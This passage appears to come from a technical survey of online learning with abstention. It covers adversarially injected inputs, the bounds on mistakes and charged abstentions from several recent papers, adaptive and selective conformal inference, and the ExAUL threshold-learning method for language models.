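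Waymo's self-driving taxis had this kind of problem without any attacker during a power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed replies and added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes cars that froze and caused traffic jams. If normal driving is the clean distribution, the injection model would treat those junctions as injected inputs and assign no penalty to any of the requests.

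In the same example, an injected input need not be malicious. Any input from outside the clean distribution counts as injected, including a scan from a newly opened clinic with a different patient population. The learner may abstain on all of that clinic's patients without penalty. An operator who wants to serve them has to redefine the clean distribution to include them.

Some systems can abstain without involving a person. Yu and Blanchard mention content moderation, where an abstention could trigger a cautious default policy. A flood of strange posts then wouldn't take up reviewers' time, but the policy might also affect honest users whose posts are unusual.

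Penalizing every abstention would account for the flood but bring back the midpoint problem. With a penalty of 0.2 per abstention, an adversary who supplies all 10,000 readings can force any learner to incur an expected loss of at least 2,000. Yu and Blanchard therefore consider unpenalized abstention on injected inputs essentially necessary for a meaningful guarantee when the adversary may corrupt a large share of the stream.

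## What is lost when the clean distribution is unknown or the labels are noisy?

For a class of VC dimension 1, a learner that knows the clean distribution makes at most 48 mistakes in a million rounds and is charged for two abstentions in expectation. Without that knowledge, the total number of mistakes and charged abstentions must grow like √T over T rounds for some classes of VC dimension 1. Algorithms published in 2026 match this growth against an oblivious adversary. If the adversary is adaptive or the labels are arbitrary, the known guarantees need further assumptions about the class.

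### A stream whose clean part looks like the rest

Edelman and Goel prove the lower bound with a tree-shaped class. The tree is like a set of nested folders, with 100 subfolders in each and a single document somewhere deep inside. Each input is a folder, labeled 1 if the document is anywhere inside it and 0 otherwise, and the class has one rule for every place the document could be. The class has VC dimension 1 because no two folders can have all four combinations of labels. If one folder contains the other, the inner one can't be labeled 1 while the outer one is labeled 0. If neither contains the other, they can't both be labeled 1.

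The adversary hides the document at random and divides 10,000 rounds into 100 blocks of 100. In the first block, it shows random subfolders of the top folder. In each later block, it moves down one level, into the subfolder that contains the document, and shows random subfolders of that one. It also picks one block at random before the start. The inputs in that block are clean, and all the others are injected.

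The stream looks the same whichever block is clean, so each abstention has a 1% chance of counting against the learner. Answering is no safer, because until the subfolder with the document has appeared, each new subfolder has at least a 1% chance of being the right one. A learner that answers 0 for every new subfolder makes about 63 mistakes, because the right subfolder appears in 63% of blocks. One that abstains on new subfolders until it has seen the right one makes no mistakes, but about 44 of its abstentions count against it. Edelman and Goel prove that no learner can get the expected total of mistakes and counted abstentions below about 20, or 0.2·√T in general.

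A learner given the clean distribution would make at most one mistake on the same stream. It could abstain without penalty on every input outside the folder that clean inputs come from, and answer 0 inside that folder until proved wrong.

Over a million rounds, the lower bound is about 200, four times the total guaranteed when the distribution is known. But this bound applies only to some classes. For blood-test thresholds, the learner that answers only where all remaining rules agree doesn't need to know the distribution, and its expected total error over a million rounds is at most about 28.

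### Fewer mistakes mean more charged abstentions

Yu and Blanchard use a similar tree, with more branches, to show how the two kinds of error trade off. Suppose a learner's expected number of charged abstentions is at most A, whatever the adversary does. The adversary shows it random subfolders of one folder. As far as the learner can tell, these inputs and the rest of the stream are clean, so it can't keep abstaining. In at least one of the first 2A rounds, it must abstain with probability at most one half. The adversary can calculate in advance which round that is and which answer the learner is likely to give, and it places the document so that this answer is wrong with probability at least 1/8. It then repeats the process one level deeper.

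With a million rounds and A = 500, this gives 1,000 stretches of 1,000 rounds, and so at least 125 expected mistakes. The theorem itself is looser but simpler. For any trade-off exponent a between 0 and 1, every learner faces some oblivious adversary that forces at least

T^a / 32 expected mistakes or T^(1−a) / 2 expected charged abstentions.

Over a million rounds, this means at least 31 mistakes or 500 charged abstentions at a = ½, and at least 988 mistakes or 16 charged abstentions at a = ¾.

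For classes of VC dimension 1, this growth is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Yu and Blanchard note that an algorithm from the 2023 paper that introduced the injection model makes at most 2T^a mistakes and T^(1−a)·log T charged abstentions in expectation. For a million rounds and a = ½, that is at most 2,000 mistakes and about 13,800 charged abstentions. Classes of higher VC dimension required new methods.

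### Holding examples out of the history

The known-distribution learner measures its remaining uncertainty with probabilities under the clean distribution. A learner that doesn't know the distribution might try to estimate these probabilities from the stream, but the adversary can flood the stream with inputs of its choice.

Edelman and Goel instead measure uncertainty by holding examples out of the history. For each set of k past examples, a score measures how much would remain uncertain about them if the learner had only the other labels. The "leave-out potential" is the sum of these scores over all such sets. For each new input, the learner calculates how much each label would lower the potential. If one label would lower it by at least a fixed cut-off, the learner predicts the opposite label. If neither would, it abstains. Each mistake therefore lowers the potential by at least the cut-off,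 and new examples can raise it only by a limited amount, so the number of mistakes is limited.

The score must have "robust witnesses" to limit the abstentions that count against the learner. A witness is a small set of past examples whose score would fall if the learner gave some other input the wrong label. It is robust if this stays true no matter which correctly labelled examples the adversary adds.

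Halfplanes, rules that give label 1 to the points on one side of a straight line, have such witnesses. For any two points, there are three possibilities: the first lies further towards the label-1 side, the second does, or neither does. The score of the two points is the number of these possibilities that still fit the other labels.

Among any seven examples, at least four have the same label. If one of those four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, its label is already certain, because each side of a line is convex. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral. Edelman and Goel prove that, once the learner has also seen an example of the opposite label, either the other labels or the true answer for some pair of corners determines one corner's label. In the second case, a wrong label for that corner would rule out the true answer for the pair and lower its score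 by at least one. Correctly labelled injections can't rule out the true answer beforehand, so they can't disable the witness.

Most examples in a large collection have many witnesses of this kind, so the learner would abstain on only a few, whatever the adversary adds. The expected totals of mistakes and charged abstentions both grow like T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, even against an adaptive adversary. But the constants are so large that, over a million rounds, the two published bounds add up to more than a million for any cut-off. Each bound falls to about 6% of rounds only when there are a billion rounds.

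The result is still notable because, as Edelman and Goel point out, earlier work showed that halfplanes can't be learned robustly when an attacker adds correctly labelled training examples and the learner can't abstain. That attacker can add any number of examples to cause an error on one chosen test point. In the injection model, such an attack causes only one mistake in a long stream if the learner classifies the added examples correctly or abstains on them.

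### Guessing which inputs were clean

Yu and Blanchard's AbstainBoost was the first algorithm with a guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension. A learner with a sample of clean inputs could use them to estimate the shattering probabilities that the known-distribution algorithm needs. The clean inputs aren't identified, so AbstainBoost runs a separate weak learner for each set of rounds that might be clean, up to a certain size, and at least one of these sets is in fact clean.

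Even with a correct guess, some of the probabilities are too small to estimate directly. The weak learner avoids this by instead choosing the highest level k for which every shattering probability up to level k is more than ε times the one before it. A sample of order d²/ε is enough to estimate these ratios well enough, and the chance of abstaining on a clean input at that level is of order ε.

With this part of the method, a hospital could also benefit from a set of old scans that it knows to be clean. Given the right sample, the weak learner makes fewer than 5d²·log(1/ε) mistakes and has at most 18εT expected charged abstentions. With d = 1, ε = 1% and a million rounds, that is at most 23 mistakes and 180,000 expected charged abstentions. The number of mistakes hardly depends on the length of the stream. But the proof requires about 30 million clean inputs, more than the stream contains.

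AbstainBoost then has to combine the weak learners without knowing which guess was right. Suppose the learner with the right guess makes at most 20 mistakes. AbstainBoost can ignore any learner that has made more. If a remaining learner has answered 10,000 times, at least 99.8% of its answers were right. AbstainBoost therefore disregards each learner's answers until that learner has given a minimum number of them, and follows the majority of the learners that still answer. When too few still answer, it repeats the procedure with a lower minimum.

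Each repetition discards some of the good learner's answers, and every discarded answer may become a charged abstention. The number of guesses is enormous, and the number of repetitions grows with its logarithm. Against an oblivious adversary, the upper bounds are of order T^(3a) for mistakes and d²·T^(1−a) for charged abstentions, ignoring logarithms, for a up to ⅓. At a = ¼, both grow like T^(3/4). The lower bound allows much slower growth, of order √T for each, and as of February 2026 it was unclear whether the upper or the lower bounds could be improved.

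### A potential built from the observed data

In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues closed this gap for oblivious adversaries with a potential that requires no guessing. They call a set of past examples shattered if, however its members are relabeled, some rule fits the new labels and the labels of all the other past examples. Each shattered set of k examples adds β^k to the potential, so the empty set adds 1. As with a known distribution, the learner abstains if each label would leave more than three quarters of the current potential, and otherwise predicts the label that would leave more.

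The illness intervals from the PQ learning example show how this works. Suppose β is 0.01 and all 99 readings so far have been healthy. Any one of them could have been ill instead, and so could any two neighbours, so the potential is

1 + 99 × 0.01 + 98 × 0.01² ≈ 2.00.

If a new reading between two earlier ones is healthy, the potential rises to 2.01. If the new reading is ill, the interval must contain it, so only that reading and its two neighbours remain uncertain, and the potential falls to 1.03. The learner answers "healthy" because a mistake would reduce the potential this much. With fewer than 38 healthy readings so far, a mistake would have reduced the potential by less than a quarter, and the learner would have abstained.

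Adding up the shattered sets avoids a problem with using their share of all sets of a given size, which would estimate a probability. The adversary could shrink that share by injecting thousands of copies of one reading. Changing the label of a single copy would contradict the others, so none of the copies is shattered, and the share falls towards zero even though the learner is as uncertain as before.

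A mistake reduces the potential to at most three quarters of its value, and any other round multiplies it by at most 1 + β. Since it can never fall below 1, the share of rounds with a mistake is at most

ln(1 + β) / ln(4(1 + β)/3),

or about 3.5β when β is small.

The limit on charged abstentions comes from exchangeability. An oblivious adversary fixes the injected inputs in advance, so every ordering of the clean inputs is equally likely. The potential doesn't depend on the order of the history, so when the i-th clean input arrives, the learner's decision depends only on which of the i clean inputs came last. An input is "bad" if the learner would abstain on it when it came last. A bad input must belong to shattered sets that make up a substantial share of the potential. No shattered set has more than d members, so at most about 2d/β inputs can be bad, and the probability that the last one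 is bad is at most about 2d/(βi).

Illness intervals have VC dimension 2. Over a million rounds with β = 0.001, these bounds give at most about 3,500 mistakes and 26,000 expected charged abstentions. With β = 0.01, they give 33,000 mistakes and 3,600 charged abstentions. If the learner knew the clean distribution, the bounds would be 96 mistakes and two charged abstentions.

The final version of the algorithm gives older examples more weight, so the learner resolves old uncertainties first. This removes a logarithmic factor and leaves on the order of T^a mistakes and d·T^(1−a) charged abstentions. With β = √(d/T), both are of order √(dT).

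Blanchard and colleagues combine several copies of the tree to prove a lower bound with a matching growth rate. For every d up to T/1024, there is a class for which the total must be at least √(dT)/1024. With d = 1 and a million rounds, this is only about one error, so Edelman and Goel's bound of 200 is more informative.

The proof does not require the clean inputs to be independent draws. The adversary could even choose all of them, as long as they arrived in random order. If it also chose the order, it could save the most difficult inputs for when the learner would abstain on them.

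### When abstaining hides the label

With censored feedback, the exchangeability argument fails if the same algorithm is run on the labelled examples alone. The learner's own decisions determine which examples have labels, so the labelled clean inputs are no longer in random order.

Blanchard and colleagues solve this by keeping every input in the history without its label. The learner uses a label only after a mistake, to discard the rules that would have made the same mistake. Mistakes occur only when the learner answers, so it always sees the labels it needs. The set of remaining rules depends on the order of the clean inputs, so the proof has to cover every set that could arise. To keep the number of possible sets manageable, the learner periodically restores all the rules it has discarded. With d = 1, β = 0.001 and a million rounds, it does so about every 14,000 rounds.

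The bound on mistakes roughly quadruples, and the bound on charged abstentions gains a term of order d·log³T. For long streams, hidden labels therefore change the bounds by only a constant factor.

### When the adversary reacts

Swapping two clean inputs could change what an adaptive adversary injects between them, so we can no longer compare orderings within the same history. Edelman and Goel's witnesses avoid this problem because they work regardless of which correctly labelled examples the adversary adds, but not every class is known to have such witnesses.

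Yu and Blanchard handle adaptive adversaries with a different condition, finite reduction dimension. Each set of at most ℓ labelled examples defines a subclass, which contains the rules in the class that fit all of those examples. The ℓ-reduction dimension is the smallest D such that, for every n ≥ D, we can tell apart at most n^D of these subclasses on any n test inputs. It resembles the VC dimension, which limits how many ways the class can label n inputs.

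The thresholds consistent with a set of labelled examples always form a range, which may be empty. On ten test readings, we can distinguish 66 nonempty ranges, or 67 subclasses including the empty one, far fewer than the 10³ that a reduction dimension of 3 allows. For linear classifiers with p features, the reduction dimension is at most of order p²ℓ. Yu and Blanchard say they know of no natural class with finite VC dimension and infinite reduction dimension.

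The condition matters because the learner estimates shattering probabilities from a sample, and an adaptive adversary can steer the learner towards a subclass of surviving rules for which the sample gives inaccurate estimates. If few subclasses are possible, a moderately large sample gives accurate estimates for all of them at once. The learner also updates its rules only after a mistake, which keeps the number of labelled examples ℓ small.

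Blanchard and colleagues combine this idea with their potential. Let D be the reduction dimension for ℓ of order d·log T. Their algorithm makes on the order of T^a + d²D·log⁴T mistakes and d²D·T^(1−a)·log⁴T expected charged abstentions, even with censored feedback. The growth with T is nearly the best possible, but the other factors are very large. For linear classifiers with two features and a = ½, the bound on charged abstentions falls below the number of rounds only after more than 10^19 rounds, ignoring constants.

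### Arbitrary labels

All these methods discard any rule that contradicts a label, so one false label can eliminate the true rule. Montasser (also November 2026) lets the adversary choose every label, including those of clean inputs. The learner then aims to make not many more mistakes than the best rule in the class, again with few penalized abstentions. Montasser notes that the only earlier guarantee without true labels was Heinzler's (2025), for thresholds with random classification noise, in which each label has some chance of being flipped.

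Montasser's method relies on brackets. A bracket is a pair of rules, a lower and an upper, where the upper rule gives label 1 wherever the lower one does. It encloses every rule between them. For example, the thresholds 0.50 and 0.51 enclose every threshold between them, and they disagree only on readings from 0.50 up to 0.51.

Each bracket defines an expert that answers where its two rules agree and abstains where they differ. When the expert answers, it gives the same label as every rule inside the bracket, so it errs only when they all do. This solves the earlier problem with a finite list of thresholds, because a bracket expert abstains in the gaps between thresholds, and abstaining on injected inputs is not penalized.

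If the learner knew the clean distribution, it could choose the brackets in advance and run exponential weights over their experts. Suppose clean readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the learner uses 1,000 brackets of equal width. In a million rounds, it would on average make at most 1,858 more mistakes than the best threshold. Each expert would abstain on 0.1% of clean readings, so the expected number of charged abstentions would be at most 1,000.

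When the distribution is unknown, the learner builds its brackets from the data:

1. It divides the rounds into blocks of length T^(1−a) and abstains throughout the first block.
2. At the start of each later block, it constructs brackets that together enclose every rule in the class. The two rules in each bracket must agree on every input seen so far.
3. Within the block, it runs exponential weights over the experts, starting with equal weights.

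For thresholds, there is one bracket for each gap between neighbouring readings, plus one at each end. The learner doesn't need to know which readings were clean, because if the two rules of a bracket agree on every reading, they also agree on the clean ones. With many clean readings, the two rules can then differ only on a small share of the clean distribution. Injected readings can only make the gaps smaller, even if an adaptive adversary chooses them after seeing all the clean ones.

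With a million rounds and blocks of 10,000, there are 99 blocks after the first. The learner uses at most about a million experts in each block, which limits its regret to 263 mistakes per block. Over all the blocks, it makes on average at most about 26,000 more mistakes than the best threshold. When it starts its first block with at least 10,000 clean readings already collected, it has made fewer than 20,000 abstentions that count against it. From then on, if clean readings are spread evenly, an expert abstains on at most about 0.1% of them.

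For halfspaces with p features, Montasser proves that the expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best halfspace by at most order

√(T^(1+a) · p · log(pT)),

with expected charged abstentions of order T^(1−a) + p²·log p·log²T. At a = ⅓, both grow like T^(2/3), apart from logarithms and the number of features. If some halfspace fits every label, the learner makes only of order T^a·p·log(pT) mistakes, so both can grow like √T. This is better than Edelman and Goel's T^(2/3) for halfplanes, and it too holds against adaptive adversaries. With censored feedback, similar bounds hold when the learner is compared with the best rule on the rounds it answers.

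Adapting AbstainBoost to arbitrary labels would not give such a bound, because its method of combining learners multiplies the best learner's mistakes by a large factor. This does little harm if that learner makes 20 mistakes, but it makes the guarantee useless if the learner makes 100,000.

The new guarantee does not protect accuracy on the clean inputs. Suppose the stream contains 100,000 clean readings, spread evenly and labelled by a threshold of 0.5, and 900,000 injected readings between 0.5 and 0.9 that the adversary labels "healthy". The best rule for the whole stream is then a threshold of 0.9. A learner that follows this rule has no regret, but it misclassifies about 40% of the clean readings.

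### Running times and the missing case

The table omits constant factors and, in every row but the first, logarithmic factors. The clean distribution is known only in the first row, and the labels are noisy only in the last.

| Assumption | Adversary | Mistakes | Charged abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clean distribution, VC dimension d | Adaptive | d·log T | At most 2 |
| VC dimension 1 | Adaptive | T^a | T^(1−a) |
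| Halfplanes, using robust witnesses | Adaptive | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| VC dimension d, using AbstainBoost | Oblivious | T^(3a), a ≤ ⅓ | d²·T^(1−a) |
| VC dimension d, using the potential on observed data | Oblivious | T^a | d·T^(1−a) |
| VC dimension d, reduction dimension D | Adaptive | T^a + d²D | d²D·T^(1−a) |
| Halfspaces with p features, using brackets | Adaptive | p·T^a | T^(1−a) + p² |
| Halfspaces with p features, arbitrary labels | Adaptive | √(p·T^(1+a)) more than the best rule | T^(1−a) + p² |

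All these results are theorems, and none of the figures comes from an experiment. Running the algorithms would be impractical for most classes. AbstainBoost is the most extreme case because it needs a separate learner for each possible choice of clean rounds, and there are more than 10^240 ways to choose 100 rounds out of 10,000. Using the potential on observed data avoids guessing which rounds are clean, but calculating it directly means checking every set of up to d past examples. With d = 10 and 10,000 rounds, there are about 10^33 such sets.

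Montasser's method also avoids guessing, and for thresholds it needs only one expert per gap. But for halfspaces, the number of brackets grows exponentially with the number of features, so keeping a separate weight for each expert soon becomes infeasible.

No algorithm yet has a guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension against an adaptive adversary when the clean distribution is unknown, even if all labels are true. Counting brackets doesn't resolve this, because for some classes of VC dimension 2 the number of brackets can grow arbitrarily fast as they become narrower. Yu and Blanchard expect that finite VC dimension is enough for such a guarantee. They show that it would suffice to find a learner that always keeps its mistakes low against an adaptive adversary when it starts with a clean sample much smaller than the stream. Their method of combining guesses would then extend the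 guarantee to learners that start with no clean sample.

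## Can the error rate among answered inputs be held at a target on an arbitrary stream?

The guarantees for streams with injections limit how many mistakes a learner makes, but its selective risk can still be high if it answers few inputs. A learner can control an error rate directly by becoming more cautious after each error and slightly less cautious after each success. This keeps the long-run share of errors near a target on any stream. Controlling the share among answered inputs is harder, because the learner may have to stop answering. Even when the average meets the target, there can be long runs of errors or a high error rate for one group of users.

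### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the rule in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Their method outputs a set of possible values, such as a range for tomorrow's temperature, instead of a single label. It misses if the true value falls outside the range. A working level b determines the width. If b is 0.1, the range would have contained the true value in 90% of recent rounds.

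A batch conformal method with a target miss rate of 10% would leave b at 0.1. Adaptive conformal inference changes it after every round t:

b_(t+1) = b_t + γ · (0.1 − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how fast the method reacts. Gibbs and Candès use 0.005, so each miss lowers b by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel out one miss, so b stays level when the miss rate is 10%.

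To prove the guarantee, we add up the updates over T rounds. All the intermediate levels cancel, which leaves

b_(T+1) − b_1 = γ · (0.1 · T − number of misses).

Dividing by γT gives

miss rate − 0.1 = (b_1 − b_(T+1)) / (γT).

The miss rate can therefore be far from the target only if b has moved a long way, but b's movement is limited. When b is below 0, the range contains every possible value, so the method can't miss and b rises. When b is above 1, the range is empty, so the method always misses and b falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so b stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If b starts at 0.1 and the step size γ is 0.005, b can move by at most 0.905, so the miss rate is within about 0.09 of the target after 2,000 rounds and within about 0.009 after 20,000.

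Most of this margin is below the target miss rate. Because b starts at 0.1 and can fall by at most 0.105, the miss rate after 2,000 rounds is at most about 11%, although it could be as low as 1%.

The proof uses only the update and the two extreme kinds of range. It requires no assumption about where the values come from, so it holds even if an adversary knows b and picks every value. The method does need feedback after each round on whether it missed.

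Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility, with a target miss rate of 10%. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because a version with a fixed b clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed version failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's miss rate, averaged over two years at a time, varied no more than it would if misses were independent events with a 10% probability.

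### Meeting the target with useless forecasts

The same proof shows that the guarantee can hold even if no forecast is ever both informative and right. Suppose an adversary always picks a value outside the range unless the range contains every possible value. The method misses 23 times in a row, which pushes b below 0. It then settles into a cycle of one miss followed by nine ranges that contain every possible value, so the miss rate approaches 10%.

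*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual conformal one because it holds only on average over the stream. The cancellation argument also applies to any part of the stream, but the limit it gives is loose for short stretches. In any 2,000 consecutive rounds, b moves by at most 1.01, so the miss rate is at most about 20%.

A step size of 0.05 reduces that limit to about 11%. But with this step size, three misses in a row take b from 0.1 to below 0, so the next range contains everything. A larger step therefore strengthens the guarantee but can make the forecasts less useful. A sequel, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adjusts the step size during the stream and aims for low regret on every stretch of a given length.

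Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) show in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* that low regret guarantees the right miss rate for i.i.d. data but not against an adversary. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose that in every round, the range must extend at least a distance S from the forecast to contain the true value. For a 10% target, the usual loss is 0.1 per unit of distance beyond S and 0.9 per unit short of it.

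A method that uses the distance S + 1/√t in round t has a regret of at most 200 over a million rounds, but it never misses, so its miss rate is 0% instead of 10%. Using S − 1/√t is more dangerous, because the regret is at most 1,800, which is still small for a million rounds, but the method misses every time.

The loss measures how far off the range is, not how often it misses. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* proves that controlling linearized regret is enough to control the miss rate. Linearized regret uses the slope of each round's loss instead of the loss itself. The slope is 0.1 after a hit and −0.9 after a miss, so adding up the slopes effectively counts the misses.

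### Why the target must apply to answers only

A classifier with two possible labels can use adaptive conformal inference to abstain. It answers when its prediction set contains one label and abstains when the set contains both. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so every miss is a wrong answer, leaving aside empty sets. If the miss rate over all rounds is 10%, the selective risk (the error rate among answered inputs) is 12.5% when the classifier answers 80% of inputs, 25% when it answers 40%, and 100% when it answers 10%.

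The update rule makes this problem worse because it counts each abstention as a success. An adversary can send nine inputs on which the classifier abstains, then one that it gets wrong, and repeat the pattern. The nine abstentions raise b by as much as the error lowers it, so the classifier never becomes more cautious, even though every answer it gives is wrong.

Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Online selective conformal inference* by updating only after an answer. In the simplest version of their method, OnlineSCI, the classifier answers if its confidence is above a threshold q between 0 and 1. A wrong answer raises q by γ(1 − α), a right one lowers it by γα, and an abstention leaves it unchanged. Adding up the updates over N answers gives

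number of wrong answers ≤ α · N + (1 + γ)/γ.

With a step size of 0.005, the classifier gives at most 201 more wrong answers than the target error rate allows, on a stream of any length and even if an adversary chooses the inputs. The selective risk is therefore at most about 10 percentage points above the target after 2,000 answers, and about one point above after 20,000. After 100 answers, the bound still allows every answer to be wrong. The bound depends on the number of answers rather than the number of rounds, so a classifier that rarely answers takes a long time to reach a useful guarantee.

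Other methods choose suitable calibration examples for each answered input. Sale and Ramdas (2025) found fundamental errors in the guarantees claimed for some of these methods, and their *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* gives corrected versions. Their guarantees rely on keeping the answered input exchangeable with its calibration examples, so they don't hold on arbitrary streams.

### Stopping for good

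If q reaches 1, OnlineSCI never answers again, because only an answer can change q. With a target of 10% and a starting threshold of 0.5, this happens after 112 wrong answers in a row. The selective risk then stays at 100%, which the bound allows because there were so few answers.

Humbert and colleagues prove that this risk is unavoidable for any method that has such a guarantee on arbitrary streams and gives nontrivial predictions. An adversary can make every future answer wrong, so a learner that has used up its allowance of errors can't safely answer again, and abstaining doesn't restore the allowance.

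They suggest restarting the method when it gets stuck, using all the data so far to choose new settings. Their guarantees for i.i.d. data still apply after a restart. On an adversarial stream, though, each restart allows up to 201 extra errors, so an adversary who makes every answer wrong can keep the selective risk at 100%.

For i.i.d. data, Humbert and colleagues also control the chance that the next answer is wrong, given everything so far. The steps must shrink over time so that q can converge. They recommend a step size proportional to j^(−3/4) for the j-th answer. The chance of error then approaches the target at a rate of about T^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

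Steps that shrink over time weaken the guarantee for arbitrary streams because the method reacts more slowly to late changes. If the first step is 1, the bound on the excess selective risk after 10,000 answers is 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points for a constant step of 0.005. The better choice depends on whether the user worries more about unstable predictions on a steady stream or about sudden changes.

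### What hidden labels make impossible

OnlineSCI needs labels only for the inputs it answers, so the threshold can still work under censored feedback. Hidden labels do not affect the selective risk, because an abstention counts as neither an error nor an answer. But they make it hard to tell when the learner could safely answer more often. If the model improves while the learner is abstaining, the learner gets no evidence of the improvement.

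Controlling the miss rate over all rounds is harder when some outcomes stay hidden. Tu and Giesecke (2026) prove in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* that the miss rate on rounds without feedback cannot be determined from the observed data. Their method controls the long-run miss rate if feedback is missing completely at random and the calibration data meet a further condition. Abstention violates the first condition because it hides the labels of the inputs with the lowest confidence.

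Tu and Giesecke also try to avoid ranges that contain every value. They use outcomes already known from related series, such as US stock returns when the Tokyo market opens, and cap the range at the width that the largest recent error in those series would require. But a capped range can miss, so the level no longer has an automatic lower limit, and the simple proof for adaptive conformal inference fails. The method also assumes that the other series are useful. Without such an assumption, the same observations could come from a method that never misses in a given round or from one that misses half the time.

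### Learning a threshold from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Lee, Jung and Park's *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (June 2025, revised November 2026) develops ExAUL, a method for language models. A user asks a question, the model drafts an answer, and a score between 0 and 1 measures confidence in the draft. The system shows the draft if the score reaches a threshold. The user then gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but never the correct answer. If the system abstains, it gets no feedback on the draft.

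ExAUL treats this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees only the result of its choice. The arms are 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds from 0 to 1. Scores are below 1, so ExAUL always abstains when the threshold is 1. In each round, ExAUL picks a threshold at random using exponential weights. The adversary may be adaptive.

The loss for each outcome depends on a number λ, which Lee, Jung and Park set to √T.

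| Outcome | Loss | With T = 30,000 and α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | λ / (1 + λ) | 0.994 |
| Abstention | (1 + λα) / (1 + λ) | 0.055 |

This is nearly the same as Chow's approach with an abstention penalty slightly above the target error rate. Answering a group of questions reduces the total loss only if fewer than about 5.6% of the answers are wrong.

Minimizing the loss can therefore lead to more abstention than the target requires. Suppose half the questions have an error rate of 1% and high scores, and the other half have an error rate of 8% and lower scores. Answering all of them gives a selective risk of 4.5%, which meets the 5% target. But answering the harder half incurs a higher loss than abstaining on it, so with the best threshold the model answers only the easier half.

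### What one reaction reveals

A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides information about many thresholds. Suppose the score is 0.8 and ExAUL has picked a threshold of 0.6, so it shows the answer. It would have shown the same answer with any threshold up to 0.8, so the user's reaction determines the loss for all of them. If ExAUL had picked 0.9 and abstained, the loss would be known for every threshold above 0.8, because any of those would also have led it to abstain.

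ExAUL corrects for the missing information much as EXP3-ABS, the earlier algorithm for penalized abstention, does. It adds a small term to the calculation to prevent extreme estimates when the thresholds that share a reaction have very little weight. As with EXP3-ABS, each abstention makes answering more likely in later rounds, so ExAUL doesn't get stuck abstaining forever, as OnlineSCI can.

Sharing feedback between thresholds makes a large difference to the theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with H thresholds, ExAUL's regret is at most

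4√(T · ln H) + (1 + √(T / ln H)) · ln(2/δ).

For 30,000 rounds, 1,000 thresholds and δ = 5%, this bound is about 2,070. A standard bandit algorithm that learns only about the threshold it picked has a bound of more than 40,000, which is uninformative because the loss in each round is at most 1, so the total can't exceed 30,000.

### From regret to selective risk

We can turn a regret bound into a bound on errors by comparing ExAUL with the threshold that always abstains. Suppose ExAUL gives N answers in T rounds, and W of them are wrong. Multiplying all the losses by 1 + λ removes the fractions.

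1. ExAUL's total loss is λW for the wrong answers plus (T − N)(1 + λα) for the abstentions.
2. Always abstaining would have a total loss of T(1 + λα).
3. ExAUL's loss therefore exceeds the loss from always abstaining by λW − N(1 + λα), which equals λ(W − αN) − N.
4. This excess is at most (1 + λ) times the regret, because the best threshold does at least as well as always abstaining.

Rearranging gives

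W − αN ≤ N/λ + (1 + 1/λ) · regret.

The left side, which Lee, Jung and Park call the selective risk violation, is the number of wrong answers beyond the target share. With λ = √T, both terms on the right grow like √T, so the violation per round goes to zero as the stream gets longer.

For 30,000 rounds and the other values above, the theorem allows up to about 2,250 extra wrong answers, or 0.075 per round, which is more than the target of 0.05. The upper limit on ExAUL's selective risk is then 12.5% if it answers every question, 19% if it answers half, and 75% if it answers a tenth. Reducing the violation bound to 0.01 per round would take about 1.7 million rounds.

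OnlineSCI's limit of 201 extra errors is much lower than ExAUL's and does not grow with the length of the stream. ExAUL's higher limit allows it to keep answering after a bad period. If every possible answer were wrong, ExAUL could go on making occasional errors, whereas OnlineSCI would stop answering.

The comparison also explains why the guarantee doesn't ensure that ExAUL is useful. The guarantee relies only on a threshold that never answers, so a learner that never answers satisfies it too. Lee, Jung and Park point out that always abstaining has a higher loss than any threshold that answers some questions and meets the target. Low regret should favor answering over enough rounds. But over 30,000 rounds, always abstaining has a total loss of only about 1,660, which is below the regret bound of 2,070. ExAUL could therefore abstain on every question without violating the bound, even if the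 model would have answered them all correctly.

### How ExAUL performs in experiments

ExAUL performed much better in tests than these worst-case bounds suggest. Lee, Jung and Park tested it with two language models, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, on two question sets, TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. They usually measured confidence by sampling five responses and checking how well those responses agreed with the answer. A third model, GPT-5.4-nano, compared each answer with the correct one and provided the feedback.

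These are the selective risks after 30,000 Natural Questions, with a target of 20%:

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Standard bandit algorithm | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Learner that sees feedback on every question | 16.6% | 17.2% |

ExAUL met the target with both models, while the standard bandit algorithm did not. The results depend on the quality of the feedback. GPT-5.4-nano agreed with human judgments on about 92% of a sample of answers to Natural Questions, so the selective risk could differ under human judgments. When Lee, Jung and Park reversed 20% of the feedback, ExAUL's selective risk rose to as much as 22.9%, measured against the original labels.

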